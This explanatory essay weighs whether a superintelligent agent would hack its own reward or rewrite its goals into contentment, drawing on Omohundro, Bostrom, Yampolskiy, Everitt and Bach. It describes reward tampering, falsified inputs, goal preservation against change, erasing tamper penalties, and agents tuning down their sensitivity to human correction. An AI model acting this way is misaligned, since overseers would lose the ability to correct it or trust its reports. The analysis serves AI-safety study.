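# Would a superintelligent agent give up its goals for self-induced contentment?

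## The argument and its premises

Self-induced contentment is a state in which an agent counts itself satisfied because it changed itself, not the world. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a superintelligent agent (one far better than any human at working out how to achieve its goals) to end up in that state and then lose interest in everything outside itself. The argument for this is nicknamed the Lebowski theorem. According to *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that tries to state the argument as charitably as possible, most researchers in AI alignment who have considered the idea reject it. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

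A common example in this literature is a machine that makes paperclips. Suppose it can turn any matter within reach into paperclips and tracks its progress with a counter in its memory. It can raise the counter in two ways. It can mine ore, build factories and bend wire, which takes years and may bring it into conflict with people who want the ore for something else. Or it can edit its memory to show a bigger number. Which one it picks depends on whether its goal is to make paperclips or to raise the number, and its designers' wanting paperclips doesn't determine which goal it has.

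### Goals, utility and reward

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve a final goal. The paperclip machine's designers intend paperclips to be its final goal, and steel and electricity to be instrumental goals. They intend the counter to be only a gauge.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. An expected-utility maximiser uses those numbers to choose. For each action $a$ it takes the utility $U(o)$ of every outcome $o$ that might follow, weights it by the probability of that outcome, and adds up:

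$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

The maximiser then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips, an even chance of 1,000 clips or none has an expected utility of 500, so the maximiser prefers that gamble to a certain 400. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a fixed standard and does not seek the best. If its standard is an expected 300 clips, either option will do, and it has no reason to look for a better one.

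A reward signal is the number a learning system receives as a measure of how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system adjusts its behaviour to receive more reward. Reward is easy to confuse with utility, partly because the two can coincide. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat reinforcement learning as the special case in which the agent's utility at each step is the reward it last received. But an agent can also have a utility function that takes the state of the world as its input. For that agent, reward is at most evidence about how things are going.

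Wireheading means raising one's own measure of success directly, without achieving what the measure stands for. The word comes from experiments on rats that could stimulate their own brains through an electrode. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, illustrates the idea with an imaginary counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied it is. Wireheading is reaching in and turning the counter up. Usage varies a good deal. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), extends the word to forging banknotes and paying for product reviews, arguing that both are ways to get the reward directly and skip the useful work.

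### The standard expectation

The prediction that a superintelligent agent would choose contentment conflicts with a fairly well-established account of how capable agents behave. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) describes a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro expected such systems to protect themselves, acquire resources, and guard both their utility functions and the systems that measure their utility. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) generalizes this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. For example, a machine built to make paperclips can't make any once it is destroyed, and nearly any project can use more matter and energy.

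Goal preservation, an agent's tendency to protect its present final goals from change, has a similar rationale. A machine that cares about paperclips can foresee that it would stop making them if it stopped caring. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, though the thesis has its own critics. On this view, we can't assume that a superintelligent machine would see making paperclips as a silly goal.

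The paperclip counter is a measuring device, and Omohundro expected the machine to protect such devices from corruption. Anyone who thinks the machine will deliberately corrupt the counter has to explain where Omohundro's reasoning goes wrong.

### Four routes to contentment

Writers on this subject often run together four different things that an agent might do to itself.

The simplest way is to raise the reward signal. The paperclip machine writes a bigger number into its counter and changes nothing else, so its cameras still show an empty warehouse. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of Omohundro's talk on his paper, describes a chess robot with a register that holds the number of games it has won. If the robot aims to make that number as large as possible, it can use a small subprogram that keeps adding one to the register, without playing any chess.

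An agent can also falsify its own inputs. The machine leaves the counter alone and feeds its cameras a recording of a full warehouse, so the counter works normally but goes up on false evidence. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), call the device that allows this a "delusion box". Their agent may use it to alter what it perceives in any way it likes. The short reference article *Delusion box* points out that the inputs then carry less information about the environment. An agent that falsifies its camera feed therefore loses some of its view of its surroundings, while one that falsifies its counter need not, and this difference could matter a lot if something outside threatens the agent.

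Rewriting the goal into one already met is a different case, because the agent's evidence can remain accurate. Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 depending on whether its moves are legal and who wins. The agent finds a bug that lets it submit, instead of a move, a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then values a loss as much as a win, though it can still see the board accurately. Everitt and colleagues call this hedonistic self-modification and reserve "wireheading" for tampering with the reward or evidence from the environment. Many other writers use "wireheading" for both.

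The remaining route is for the agent to stop wanting anything, by deleting its goal and putting nothing in its place. It might then behave just like the chess agent after its rewrite, since a utility function that gives every outcome a 1 also provides no reason to prefer one action to another. But deleting the goal leaves the agent with no score at all, rather than the chess agent's perfect one, so it is hard to see why a maximiser would do it unless it counted an unmet want as bad in itself.

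The closest real example Yampolskiy gives is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own heuristics and goals. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found it inactive in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it then avoided errors by doing nothing. Strictly speaking, this is goal rewriting, because Eurisko still had a goal, though a very undemanding one.

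None of these routes requires consciousness. A machine that feels nothing can change a number in memory, loop a video, or replace or delete a line of code. It is then "content" only in the sense that, by its own measure, it has nothing left to improve, or that it has stopped measuring. Consciousness matters if the contentment has to be *felt*, for example if the agent turns up its own pleasure, or if wanting nothing attracts it because that would be peaceful. Yampolskiy warns against treating the first kind of contentment as if it were the second. He knew of no method for making a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, and saw no reason to think that a system would find losing points painful.

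The argument loses some of its intuitive appeal if the machine has no feelings. People find it plausible that a machine would choose bliss because they can imagine bliss, but an unfeeling machine with a large number in its register isn't enjoying anything. Proponents must either show that the argument also works for such a machine or add the premises that a superintelligence would be conscious and would value how it feels.

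### The argument in five steps

Written out with its assumptions showing, the argument goes like this.

1. The agent can alter the states by which it measures its success.
2. What it ultimately values is that measure.
3. Altering the measure is easier than achieving the external goal.
4. The agent picks the option with the best expected result by its own measure.
5. Once content, the agent has no reason to act on the world.

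Therefore it stops pursuing external goals, and stops gathering resources too.

The first four steps are meant to establish that the agent would make itself content, and only the fifth adds that it would then become inactive. So someone could believe that a superintelligence would wirehead and still expect it to take over the planet.

**Premise 1** is the least controversial. Everitt and colleagues observe that any physical agent with versatile actuators, such as arms, could in principle damage or reprogram its own insides, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to find out how. Designers can try to put the measure out of reach, as Lenat did with Eurisko by separating the code for its reward function from the code it could modify. Yampolskiy thinks this will probably work for early systems and backfire with superintelligent ones, which could break through the barrier or get someone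 else to do it.

Most of the disagreement is about **Premise 2**. Suppose, for illustration, that the factory plan has a 90% chance of producing a million paperclips, which the counter would record correctly, and otherwise produces none. Editing the counter has a 99% chance of making it read one billion, but produces no paperclips either way. An agent that values the counter reading expects 900,000 from the factory plan and 990 million from editing, so it edits the counter. An agent that values paperclips expects 900,000 from the factory plan and none from editing, so it chooses the factory plan. Both agents know the same facts and maximise expected utility, but $U$ takes the counter reading as its input for the first agent and the number of paperclips for the second.

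*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a companion paper by Everitt and Hutter, describes both kinds of agent. One maximises reward, and reaches its highest possible utility in states where it has fixed its own reward at 1. The other has a utility function that depends on the state of the world as its internal model represents it, and has no incentive to deceive itself. Omohundro similarly says that his chess robot would lose this weakness if its utility function referred to what its designers actually want to happen in the world.

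So the premise is true of some possible agents and false of others, and people disagree about which sort a real superintelligence would be. *The Lebowski Theorem* gives the proponent's reply to Omohundro by asking why an agent explicitly rewarded for the proxy should care about the "real" goal behind it, however well it understands the difference. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* suspects that the agent would pursue neither the proxy nor the "real" goal, but some odd goal that happened to correlate with its reward, such as filling the universe with tiny chess pieces.

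The phrase "it values the measure" also describes only an agent that edits its counter or fakes its inputs. An agent that rewrites its goal would have to value being satisfied under whatever goal it then holds, which is a stranger thing to care about. An agent that deletes its goal would need yet another motive.

**Premise 3** looks obvious. In the essay's own example, a machine that wants to maximise smiles could convert the solar system into microscopic smiley faces, or it could make its cameras transmit pictures of smiley faces, which would be quicker and less risky. Another commenter reasonably asks whether this assumes a "lazy AI". A maximiser values ease only because an easy plan improves the expected result, since it is more likely to work, works sooner and uses fewer resources. If the counter has a maximum, the agent can reach it at once by editing the counter, and no number of factories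 can do better. But people who notice that their expensive machine has stopped working will probably switch it off, so lasting contentment may take more effort than a single edit.

**Premise 4** is that the agent maximises expected utility. Omohundro expects this because, by a theorem from economics, an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Bostrom is less convinced by arguments of this type. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it has little to lose from some incoherence, and may save effort by tolerating it.

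A second difficulty is that "by its own measure" is ambiguous, at least for the chess agent. Before the rewrite, its measure is chess reward, and by that measure a future self that doesn't care about winning is a bad result. The rewrite looks perfect only by the new measure. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, much depends on which of the two measures the agent uses to evaluate its future.

People who accept the earlier premises still disagree about **Premise 5**. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* predicts that advanced AI will "brick" itself, adding to its reward number in a loop and ignoring all commands. AISafety.info says wireheading could be benign in this way, but that a powerful system might act to prevent interruption. In one of the scenarios Yampolskiy lists, the machine kills people to protect its reward channel. In another, the reward number has no upper limit, and the machine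 converts the universe into memory to store an ever larger number.

A modest goal doesn't obviously help either. Bostrom imagines a maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has already made them. It could still use extra resources to recheck the count repeatedly, as long as nothing else offered a higher expected utility. Everitt and colleagues think an agent that has rewritten its goal might care only about surviving to enjoy the result, or might not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open what determines which.

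## The case that it would choose contentment

The argument is nicknamed the Lebowski theorem, after a tweet that Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at Harvard, had posted by the spring of 2018. Bach claimed that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its reward function, the rule that calculates its reward signal. The name refers to the Dude, the contented idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. He gave no definitions or proof, and *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post that shared the tweet, describes the theorem as "tongue-in-cheek".

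The idea is older than the tweet. The blog post quotes Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, whose narrator reads a history of thinking machines and learns about a "law of least resistance". A dim machine obeys, but a clever one first compares doing the task with getting out of it and picks whichever is easier. Some of Lem's machines play stupid so that people will leave them in peace. They want rest, and the passage never mentions reward. Bach's tweet is about reward, yet the blog post explains it with a third case, a machine that medicates itself until it no longer cares about paperclips. One joke can cover all three cases, but they need separate arguments because each requires the agent to care about something different.

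Bach explained his view more fully that December in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the 35C3 hackers' congress in Germany. He said that a mind's reward function consists of the things it identifies with, such as a certain state of its body or its society, and that a clever enough mind can learn to rewrite those identifications. His example is a monk who spends 20 years in a monastery learning to generate all possible pleasure in his own mind, and then has no children because they are far too much work. Evolution therefore selects against people like him, and Bach suggests that this may be why people who are clever in general can be so "stupid" about what they really want.

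One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* objects that the theorem is false of people, many of whom pursue goals far harder than getting hold of large amounts of drugs. Bach can answer that if we descend from those who couldn't or wouldn't hack their own rewards, our behaviour is poor evidence about a machine with no such ancestors. But AI systems are selected too, since developers keep the ones that do useful work and scrap the ones that sit idle. This selection only removes systems that can already hack their own reward, so it offers little reassurance about the first one that learns how.

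Bach asked whether a cryptographically secured reward function would withstand an AI that can physically modify its own hardware. He said he wasn't sure, and he made no prediction.

### From the joke to an argument

*The Lebowski Theorem* argues that for every plan that kills everyone as a side effect, there is an easier one that doesn't. An AI might dismantle the Earth for raw materials to reach its goal, or cure all disease by killing everything that could fall ill. But an AI capable of that could surely also bribe someone to change its source code, build a copy of itself with an easier reward function, or fire gamma rays at its own memory until its reward counter reads its maximum.

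The argument is strong as a claim about what the agent could do. If an AI could outwit every government on Earth, it is hard to argue that it couldn't tamper with its own hardware. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* points out that even a brute-force search for ways to raise the reward would find this method.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what the agent would prefer. An agent would treat gamma rays and iron mines as alternative means to the same end only if it wanted the counter to read high. The plan to build a copy is even odder, because the original would still have its old goal. The copy may be easy to satisfy, but that brings the original no closer to its goal unless it counts the copy's success as its own.

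### The argument from the difficulty of alignment

The essay's best supporting point comes from a dispute between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that treat our happiness as their own reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by a molecular smiley. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a machine that is shown pictures of a smiling man, a cat, a frowning woman, a smiling woman and a mountain, and is told that only the smiling people count. Even a million pictures like these may not settle whether a molecular smiley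 counts, if none of them contains one.

Many people who worry about AI reason like Yudkowsky here, and *The Lebowski Theorem* uses that reasoning against them. They tend to agree with Omohundro that a chess machine would refuse to tamper with its win counter, because it correctly represents what winning is. But if designers can give a machine a concept of winning so exact that it rejects its own most ingenious ways of cheating, they should also be able to give it an exact concept of "don't endanger humanity, and ask us if you're unsure", and alignment would be easy. If they can't, there's little reason to assume they got "winning" right. A machine whose goal goes wrong could just as well end up with a goal about its counter.

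Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remains an unsolved problem in self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity, even though many believe such machines would choose not to do it.

The essay's reply to its own argument is that a safeguard needs to fail only once. There will be many chances to get an AI's goals wrong, and any one of them could be catastrophic. As a made-up example, suppose twenty groups each build a superintelligence, and each machine independently has a 90% chance of wireheading harmlessly. The probability that all twenty do so is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that at least one does something else.

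That is a good reason not to rely on wireheading for safety. It says nothing against the prediction itself, since in the example nine machines out of ten still choose contentment. And a proponent can use the same arithmetic. An agent that can always get at its own counter has to resist every time, and a single lapse might be permanent. With a 0.1% chance of a lapse each year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about 63%. (An agent that cared about its goal would presumably work hard to bring that 0.1% down.)

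A better reply is that the argument confuses having the *intended* goal with having a goal about the *world*. The machine that makes molecular smiley faces has the wrong goal, but that goal still concerns things outside its memory, so editing a counter would not achieve it. A high counter reading is only one of many wrong goals a machine could have, so one can consistently think that alignment is very hard and that wireheading is unlikely.

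The measure used in training is a rather special candidate for a mistaken goal, because training rewards whatever raises it, even when that conflicts with the intended goal. This part of the argument holds up. People who think that alignment is hard need some reason other than the machine's intelligence to expect a mistaken goal to be about smiles or paperclips instead of the measure itself.

### Reward as a goal that all learners share

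Some proponents go further and claim that maximising return, meaning total reward over time, is a convergent *final* goal for reinforcement learners, whatever their designers chose to reward. One designer might write a function that counts the paperclips in camera images, and another might write one that scores a chessboard as a win or a loss, but the learning rule receives only the resulting number. If the agent aims to make that number as large as possible, its best move in both cases is to replace the function with one that always returns the largest number the hardware can store.

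This would also explain why designers can't prevent the problem by adding a heavy penalty for tampering with the reward code. The penalty is part of the function that the agent is about to replace, so the same edit removes it. If the agent also overwrites its running total, it erases even a penalty it has already incurred.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* supports a version of this claim for agents that maximise reward. But the claim covers everything that *learns from* reward, which is a much larger class. During training, reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and a system might end up disposed to make paperclips without having any goal that mentions reward. A commenter on *Artificial intelligence wireheading* suggests that the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* may answer the puzzle, and at least one defender of the bolder claim has since given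 up most of it because of that essay. The remaining claim covers only agents that satisfy Premise 2, meaning that they ultimately value their measure.

Proponents can also drop the assumption that the agent acts as a single unit. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes an AI in which one module picks whichever action another module rates most highly. If the first module gets good at predicting the ratings, it could start choosing actions that lead the second to give inflated ratings later, or it could rewire the second module directly. This would be wireheading even if the AI as a whole had a good goal about the world. The result might not look much like contentment, however, because an AI whose value system has become more or less random, but which is otherwise competent, could go on acting and do a lot of harm.

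### Changing desires instead of the world

The advice to change your desires when you can't satisfy them is ancient. In the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, which Buddhist tradition counts as the Buddha's first sermon, suffering arises from craving and ends when craving ends. The Stoic Epictetus tells readers of his *Enchiridion* to wish for events to happen as they do. Seneca's twenty-first letter to Lucilius repeats Epicurus's advice to a friend who wanted to make a young man named Pythocles rich, which was to reduce the young man's desires instead of adding to his money.

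Bach draws on this tradition when he says that nirvana "seems to be the obvious attractor" for a mind able to change its own reward function. In a later interview, according to the show notes in Lifeboat Foundation's *Simulation #409 Dr. Joscha Bach*, he contrasted changing how one perceives with changing the physical world, and suggested that an upgrade to perception is really an upgrade to will or desire.

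If the wisest people in several traditions came to similar conclusions about contentment, perhaps a superintelligence would too. This is probably the most attractive form of the case, because it presents contentment as an achievement rather than a malfunction. But the ancient advice is much less like wireheading than it first appears, because none of these teachers recommends believing something false. Epictetus, for example, wants his students to see exactly what is and isn't in their power. The equivalent for a machine would be to rewrite or give up its goals while keeping its evidence accurate. The teachers didn't all recommend inactivity either. The Stoic Marcus Aurelius governed an empire, and by tradition the Buddha taught for decades after his awakening.

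A deeper problem is that the advice is for someone who already wants peace of mind. Epicurus thinks we want a pleasant, untroubled life and that wealth is a poor way to get it. For someone with that final goal, trimming desires is the better plan. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips has no such reason to trim its desires, since an unmet desire needn't hurt it and peace of mind wouldn't produce paperclips. To apply the advice to every superintelligence, a proponent has to claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to value peace, whatever it valued at first. That claim directly conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

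### How much effort matters

Bach's theorem compares tasks by how hard they are, and so does Premise 3. A plain expected-utility maximiser doesn't mind difficulty as such. But suppose an agent did mind delay and effort, and scored each plan $a$ like this:

$$V(a)=\gamma^{t(a)}\,p(a)\,u(a)-c\,e(a)$$

Here $u(a)$ is the utility if the plan works (failure counts as zero), $p(a)$ is the chance that it works, $t(a)$ is the number of years until it pays off, and $e(a)$ is the effort it takes. The parameters $\gamma$ and $c$ describe the agent's attitudes, where $\gamma$ is the share of a payoff's value that remains after each year of waiting and $c$ is the weight the agent gives each unit of effort.

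With $\gamma=1$ and $c=0$, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A thousand years of hard labour is then worth the same as a moment's work if both have the same expected payoff. With $\gamma=0.95$, a payoff 20 years away keeps about 36% of its value, so a factory that takes 20 years needs a payoff nearly three times as large to match an instant edit.

This helps the argument only if the agent values the edit. For an agent that values actual paperclips, editing the counter has $u(a)=0$, and no choice of $\gamma$ or $c$ can raise its score above zero. A large penalty on effort can make the factory a bad plan too, but then the agent's best option is to do nothing, which also scores zero and takes no effort. Real laziness therefore leads to the machines Lem describes, which avoid drudgery, and doesn't support Bach's account of a machine that hacks its reward.

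So ease can't replace Premise 2, and when Premise 2 is true, the argument often works without ease. Effort can even be a reason not to self-modify. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a formal model in which an agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases the value it expects, because otherwise the change wouldn't be worth the effort. In this model, an agent that already expects the highest possible value has no reason to change itself.

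A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that even a machine that refuses to touch its counter or its cameras will still look for the easiest way to satisfy its goal without doing anything it recognises as cheating. The machine might conclude, for example, that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop.

This argument is ingenious, and it may be right for one kind of goal. If the agent values the total number of paperclips in existence, and that total really is infinite, another factory doesn't increase it. The agent has then discovered that its goal was badly specified, rather than fooled itself. An agent that values the paperclips *it* makes would keep making them. Another commenter objects that if the agent has to avoid noticing that it is cheating, it must both know and not know what an action does. People manage this kind of doublethink fairly often,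 but it is hard to see why greater intelligence would make it more likely.

### What an agent can change in itself

Some forms of self-modification are already becoming common. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) lists things that current systems revise, including their prompts, code, tools, stored memories and the rules by which they learn.

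Premise 1 specifically requires that the agent can alter the states by which it measures its success. Existing designs often hold these states fixed. Perrier (2026) gives two examples in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*. A Gödel machine, a theoretical program, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, and it proves this against a fixed background. More practical coding agents rewrite their own code but keep the same benchmarks.

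Perrier thinks that there is a principle behind this. Modification is something that one part does to another, so the part doing the modifying must stay unmodified at least while the change happens. He then asks what happens when a system can also rewrite the tests by which it tells its own features apart. In his formalism, an operator $\hat U$ updates the system and an operator $\hat R$ produces its description of itself. If the self-description relies on tests that the update changes, then outside some special cases

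$$\hat R\,\hat U\neq\hat U\,\hat R$$

Updating first and then describing gives a different result from describing first and then updating. Perrier concludes that whether such a system remains the same system over time depends on which part an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

The paper is still under review, and its theorems concern identity and don't mention reward. They don't rule out the simplest kind of wireheading, because an arm that holds a soldering iron to a memory chip can stay unchanged. The principle also allows an agent to change itself piece by piece, keeping a different part fixed each time. But if an agent rewrites its goal, its tests and its self-model together, the claim that it makes *itself* content is harder to support. After such a thorough change, there may be no settled fact about whether the contented system is the one that made the decision.

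Wang and colleagues examine a different limit, that an agent can damage its own ability to learn. Their agent accepts a change to itself only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility on the limited evidence it has. Suppose it sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever that improves its utility. A polynomial of degree $d$ can reproduce any labelling of $d+1$ points, so the agent gets better at fitting the examples it has already seen. With no cap on the degree, it can eventually fit any labelling, and a perfect fit then doesn't help it predict the next point.

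Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of being able to learn, whatever the source of the data, survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the rules the agent could reach, taken together. Capacity here means, roughly, how many examples the rules can fit under every possible labelling. They propose a gate that admits a change only if it clearly reduces errors on separate test data and keeps capacity under a preset cap. But the agent may have reason to weaken the gate, so the gate needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. They don't claim to have fully solved this regress.

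Wireheading is still possible, because an agent that cares only about its counter loses nothing if it stops learning, as long as nothing threatens the counter. The result matters more at an earlier stage, because an agent that rewrites itself carelessly may ruin its ability to learn long before it becomes superintelligent. Whoever defines utility in this model also decides whether it accounts for resource use, and so whether the agent has a reason to avoid effort.

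The same three researchers have since described something closer to contentment. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) suggest that if human correction tends to lower an agent's expected utility, the agent may have an incentive to make itself less sensitive to correction. In their minimal example, a learner learns from both task reward and human feedback, and edits its learning rule until the weight on feedback is close to zero, while continuing to improve at its task. They also describe edits that reduce the "internal availability of regret", for instance by giving less weight to evidence that the agent was wrong.

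Their experimental support is a small synthetic study, and they don't claim to have seen this in deployed systems. Still, it is perhaps the most believable way for self-induced contentment to begin, because the agent doesn't have to value a counter or want peace. It could become satisfied with itself just by no longer registering some of its failures, and it could stay very busy.

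## The case that it would keep its goals

An agent can only choose using the goals it has at the time. When it considers rewriting them, the goals it would have afterwards can't influence the decision because it doesn't have them yet. The standard reply to the Lebowski theorem is that a capable agent therefore judges a change to its own mind as it would any other action, by how well it serves its present goals. We can call this the current-goals test.

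Write $U_{\text{now}}$ for the agent's present utility function and $U_{\text{later}}$ for the one it would have after a modification $m$. The test gives the modification this score:

$$EU(m)=\sum_o P(o\mid m)\,U_{\text{now}}(o)$$

The later utility function affects the decision only through $P(o\mid m)$, by changing what the agent will go on to do. The paperclip machine's factory plan, for example, has an expected yield of 900,000 clips. If the machine instead adopted a goal that gives every outcome a score of one billion, its later self would be perfectly satisfied and would build nothing. The machine makes this choice using $U_{\text{now}}$, so the new goal's score doesn't count, and the switch is worth zero because it produces no clips.

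In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the argument to advice for a chess player, who should resist a change of goal if it would mean playing less chess.

### The chess machine

Omohundro (2024), a Polish reprint of the 2008 paper on AI drives, contains the example people usually cite. A chess machine's utility is the total number of games it will win over its future. To estimate that number, it needs a model of the world and of itself acting in it, and it keeps a running count of its wins in memory. Suppose it considers adding a routine that only increments the count. Its model predicts that the altered machine would spend its time incrementing and win no extra games, so it rejects the routine. Omohundro expects it to work hard to prevent anything similar from happening to it.

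The chess robot in Omohundro's talk, which would happily increment its register, could be just as clever. It only has a different goal.

The machine has even more reason to protect the goal itself. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function so that it loves burning them. By its original values, this could be far worse than death, because the agent would go on to burn books. Omohundro expects such agents to keep several copies of their utility functions and use error correction and encryption to detect changes. He also expects them to write their goals out explicitly, because a goal that is only implicit in a complicated circuit might not survive the next upgrade.

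For software agents, Bostrom considers keeping the same goals even more fundamental than survival. A paperclip machine can accept deletion if an exact copy carries on its work, whereas surviving with a different goal does nothing for paperclips. The contented version of the machine would have the same hardware and memories, but from the present machine's point of view it might as well be scrap. (This applies only to final goals. The machine will drop steel for plastic as soon as plastic works better.)

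### Gandhi and the pill

Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows the pill would make him more likely to kill, and he doesn't want that now. Yudkowsky takes this to support a "folk theorem" that, under ordinary circumstances, rational agents modify themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences over final outcomes.

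Gandhi refuses the pill because of what would happen to other people. He isn't avoiding self-deception, since after taking the pill he would sincerely want to kill and would know whether he had succeeded. The chess machine's choice about its counter, by contrast, could be explained as only a refusal to deceive itself.

Suppose the pill would also make him blissfully happy, and glad afterwards that he had taken it. That later gladness reflects $U_{\text{later}}$. His future happiness gives him a reason to take the pill now only to the extent that he already values being happy, and he has to weigh it against everything else he values. Most people value their own happiness, which may be why "it would be happier afterwards" sounds like a reason that should persuade anyone.

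An agent could have mixed goals of this kind too. Suppose the paperclip machine's present utility is

$$U_{\text{now}}=N+wS$$

where $N$ is the number of paperclips, $S$ is its own satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is how many clips it would trade for going from no satisfaction to complete satisfaction. If it expects 900,000 clips and a satisfaction of 0.5 from carrying on, and no clips and complete satisfaction from rewriting itself, it should rewrite itself only if $w$ is above 1.8 million. With $w=0$, no amount of later happiness makes any difference. And if the machine becomes able to make a trillion clips, $w$ has to exceed two trillion. For this agent, greater ability makes contentment *less* tempting, unless it can also find a way to expand its satisfaction without limit.

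The same test applies to the other routes to contentment. An agent that deletes its goal makes no paperclips either. On false inputs, Yampolskiy quotes Daniel Dewey's argument that an agent that tampered with its sensors would have evidence of the tampering in its own history. A properly designed utility function would then treat the sensors as unreliable, so the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

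### The Gödel machine

Omohundro predicts that capable agents will adopt the current-goals test. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, instead built it into the design of the Gödel machine. The machine may rewrite even its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

The rule allows a Gödel machine to change its goal. A machine that wants to win chess games could adopt another goal if it proved that it would win more games that way. The rule also doesn't prevent wireheading, because it protects whatever goal the machine starts with, including a bad one. If the machine's present utility is the future value of its counter, it may be easy to prove that incrementing the counter is useful, and the machine would then wirehead.

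### What the reply denies and what it assumes

The reply accepts Premise 1, that the agent can alter its measure of success. It can also accept Premise 3, because editing the counter, however easy, is pointless if it achieves nothing the agent wants. It relies on Premise 4, that the agent picks the best expected result by its own measure, meaning the measure it has when it chooses. It rejects Premise 2, that the agent ultimately values the measure.

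When Premise 2 is true, the current-goals test favours wireheading. Omohundro accepts this and uses it to explain why people are vulnerable to addictive drugs. He imagines a chess machine that we evolved rather than designed, and that had no access to its own internals. Its utility function might come to be "maximise this counter", with the counter wired to a sensor that registers wins. If we later gave the machine access to its internals, it would be right to conclude that it could do much better by raising the counter directly than by playing chess.

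This concession is substantial because training a modern AI system is arguably more like evolution than like writing down a goal. Omohundro predicts in his abstract that almost all systems will protect their measures of utility from corruption, but the evolved machine wouldn't. His prediction therefore needs a separate argument about the goals that training produces.

The agent must also represent its goal accurately. Omohundro's conclusion depends on "games of chess" and "winning" being correctly represented in the machine's internal model. Even then, the machine may discover that the world doesn't contain the sort of things its goal refers to. It would then have to translate the goal into new terms, a case Bostrom mentions in a footnote, and the old goal may not determine which translation is right. If, under one translation, the goal were already achieved, the machine could end up content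 without choosing to be.

The argument also depends on foresight. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but Yampolskiy objects that an agent who finds a pill in real life wouldn't. He argues that even an agent with superhuman 99% accuracy in judging changes to its reward function would get one in a hundred wrong, so a superintelligence making trillions of decisions per second would go astray as soon as it was turned on.

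The calculation treats nearly every decision as a decision about self-modification. A machine that fears mistakes can make very few such changes, test them on copies first, and refuse any whose effects it doesn't understand. Mistakes also don't lead especially towards contentment, since a botched edit might leave the machine wanting staples. But contentment could be harder to leave than other accidental goals. A machine that wants staples may go on revising itself and slip again, while a machine that wants nothing has no reason to touch its code. Over a long series of slips, that could matter a lot. (A machine that became too protective of its goal to revise itself at all would be stuck as well, so the drift needn't end in contentment.)

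Bostrom's rationale also requires the agent's goal to extend into the future. If the paperclip machine cares only about clips made in the next hour, it has no reason to care whether its goal changes tomorrow.

Yampolskiy also raises the possibility that an agent which fully understood its design would realise that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and could then switch to easier ones. But this seems to confuse a description of the agent with something the agent wants. Gandhi can know that he acts on whatever desires he has without wanting desires that are easier to satisfy. An agent that did want this would have an unusual final goal, and switching to easier goals would pass the current-goals test.

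### The exceptions

Omohundro and Bostrom both say an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its final goals. Bostrom lists four such situations, which differ in whether they could lead to contentment.

The most direct reason for an agent to give up its goals would be a preference about what its goals are. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. If we replace compassion with contentment, the agent has a strong reason to make itself content. Omohundro describes an extreme version, a system whose utility is the total time during which its own utility function is defined as $U=0$. To get any utility, it has to set the function to a constant zero. After that it has no motivation to do anything, including changing back. Omohundro thinks such a system is unlikely in practice, because designers want to direct what a system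 does and not just what it represents internally. That seems right for goals that people write by hand, though someone could build such a system on purpose.

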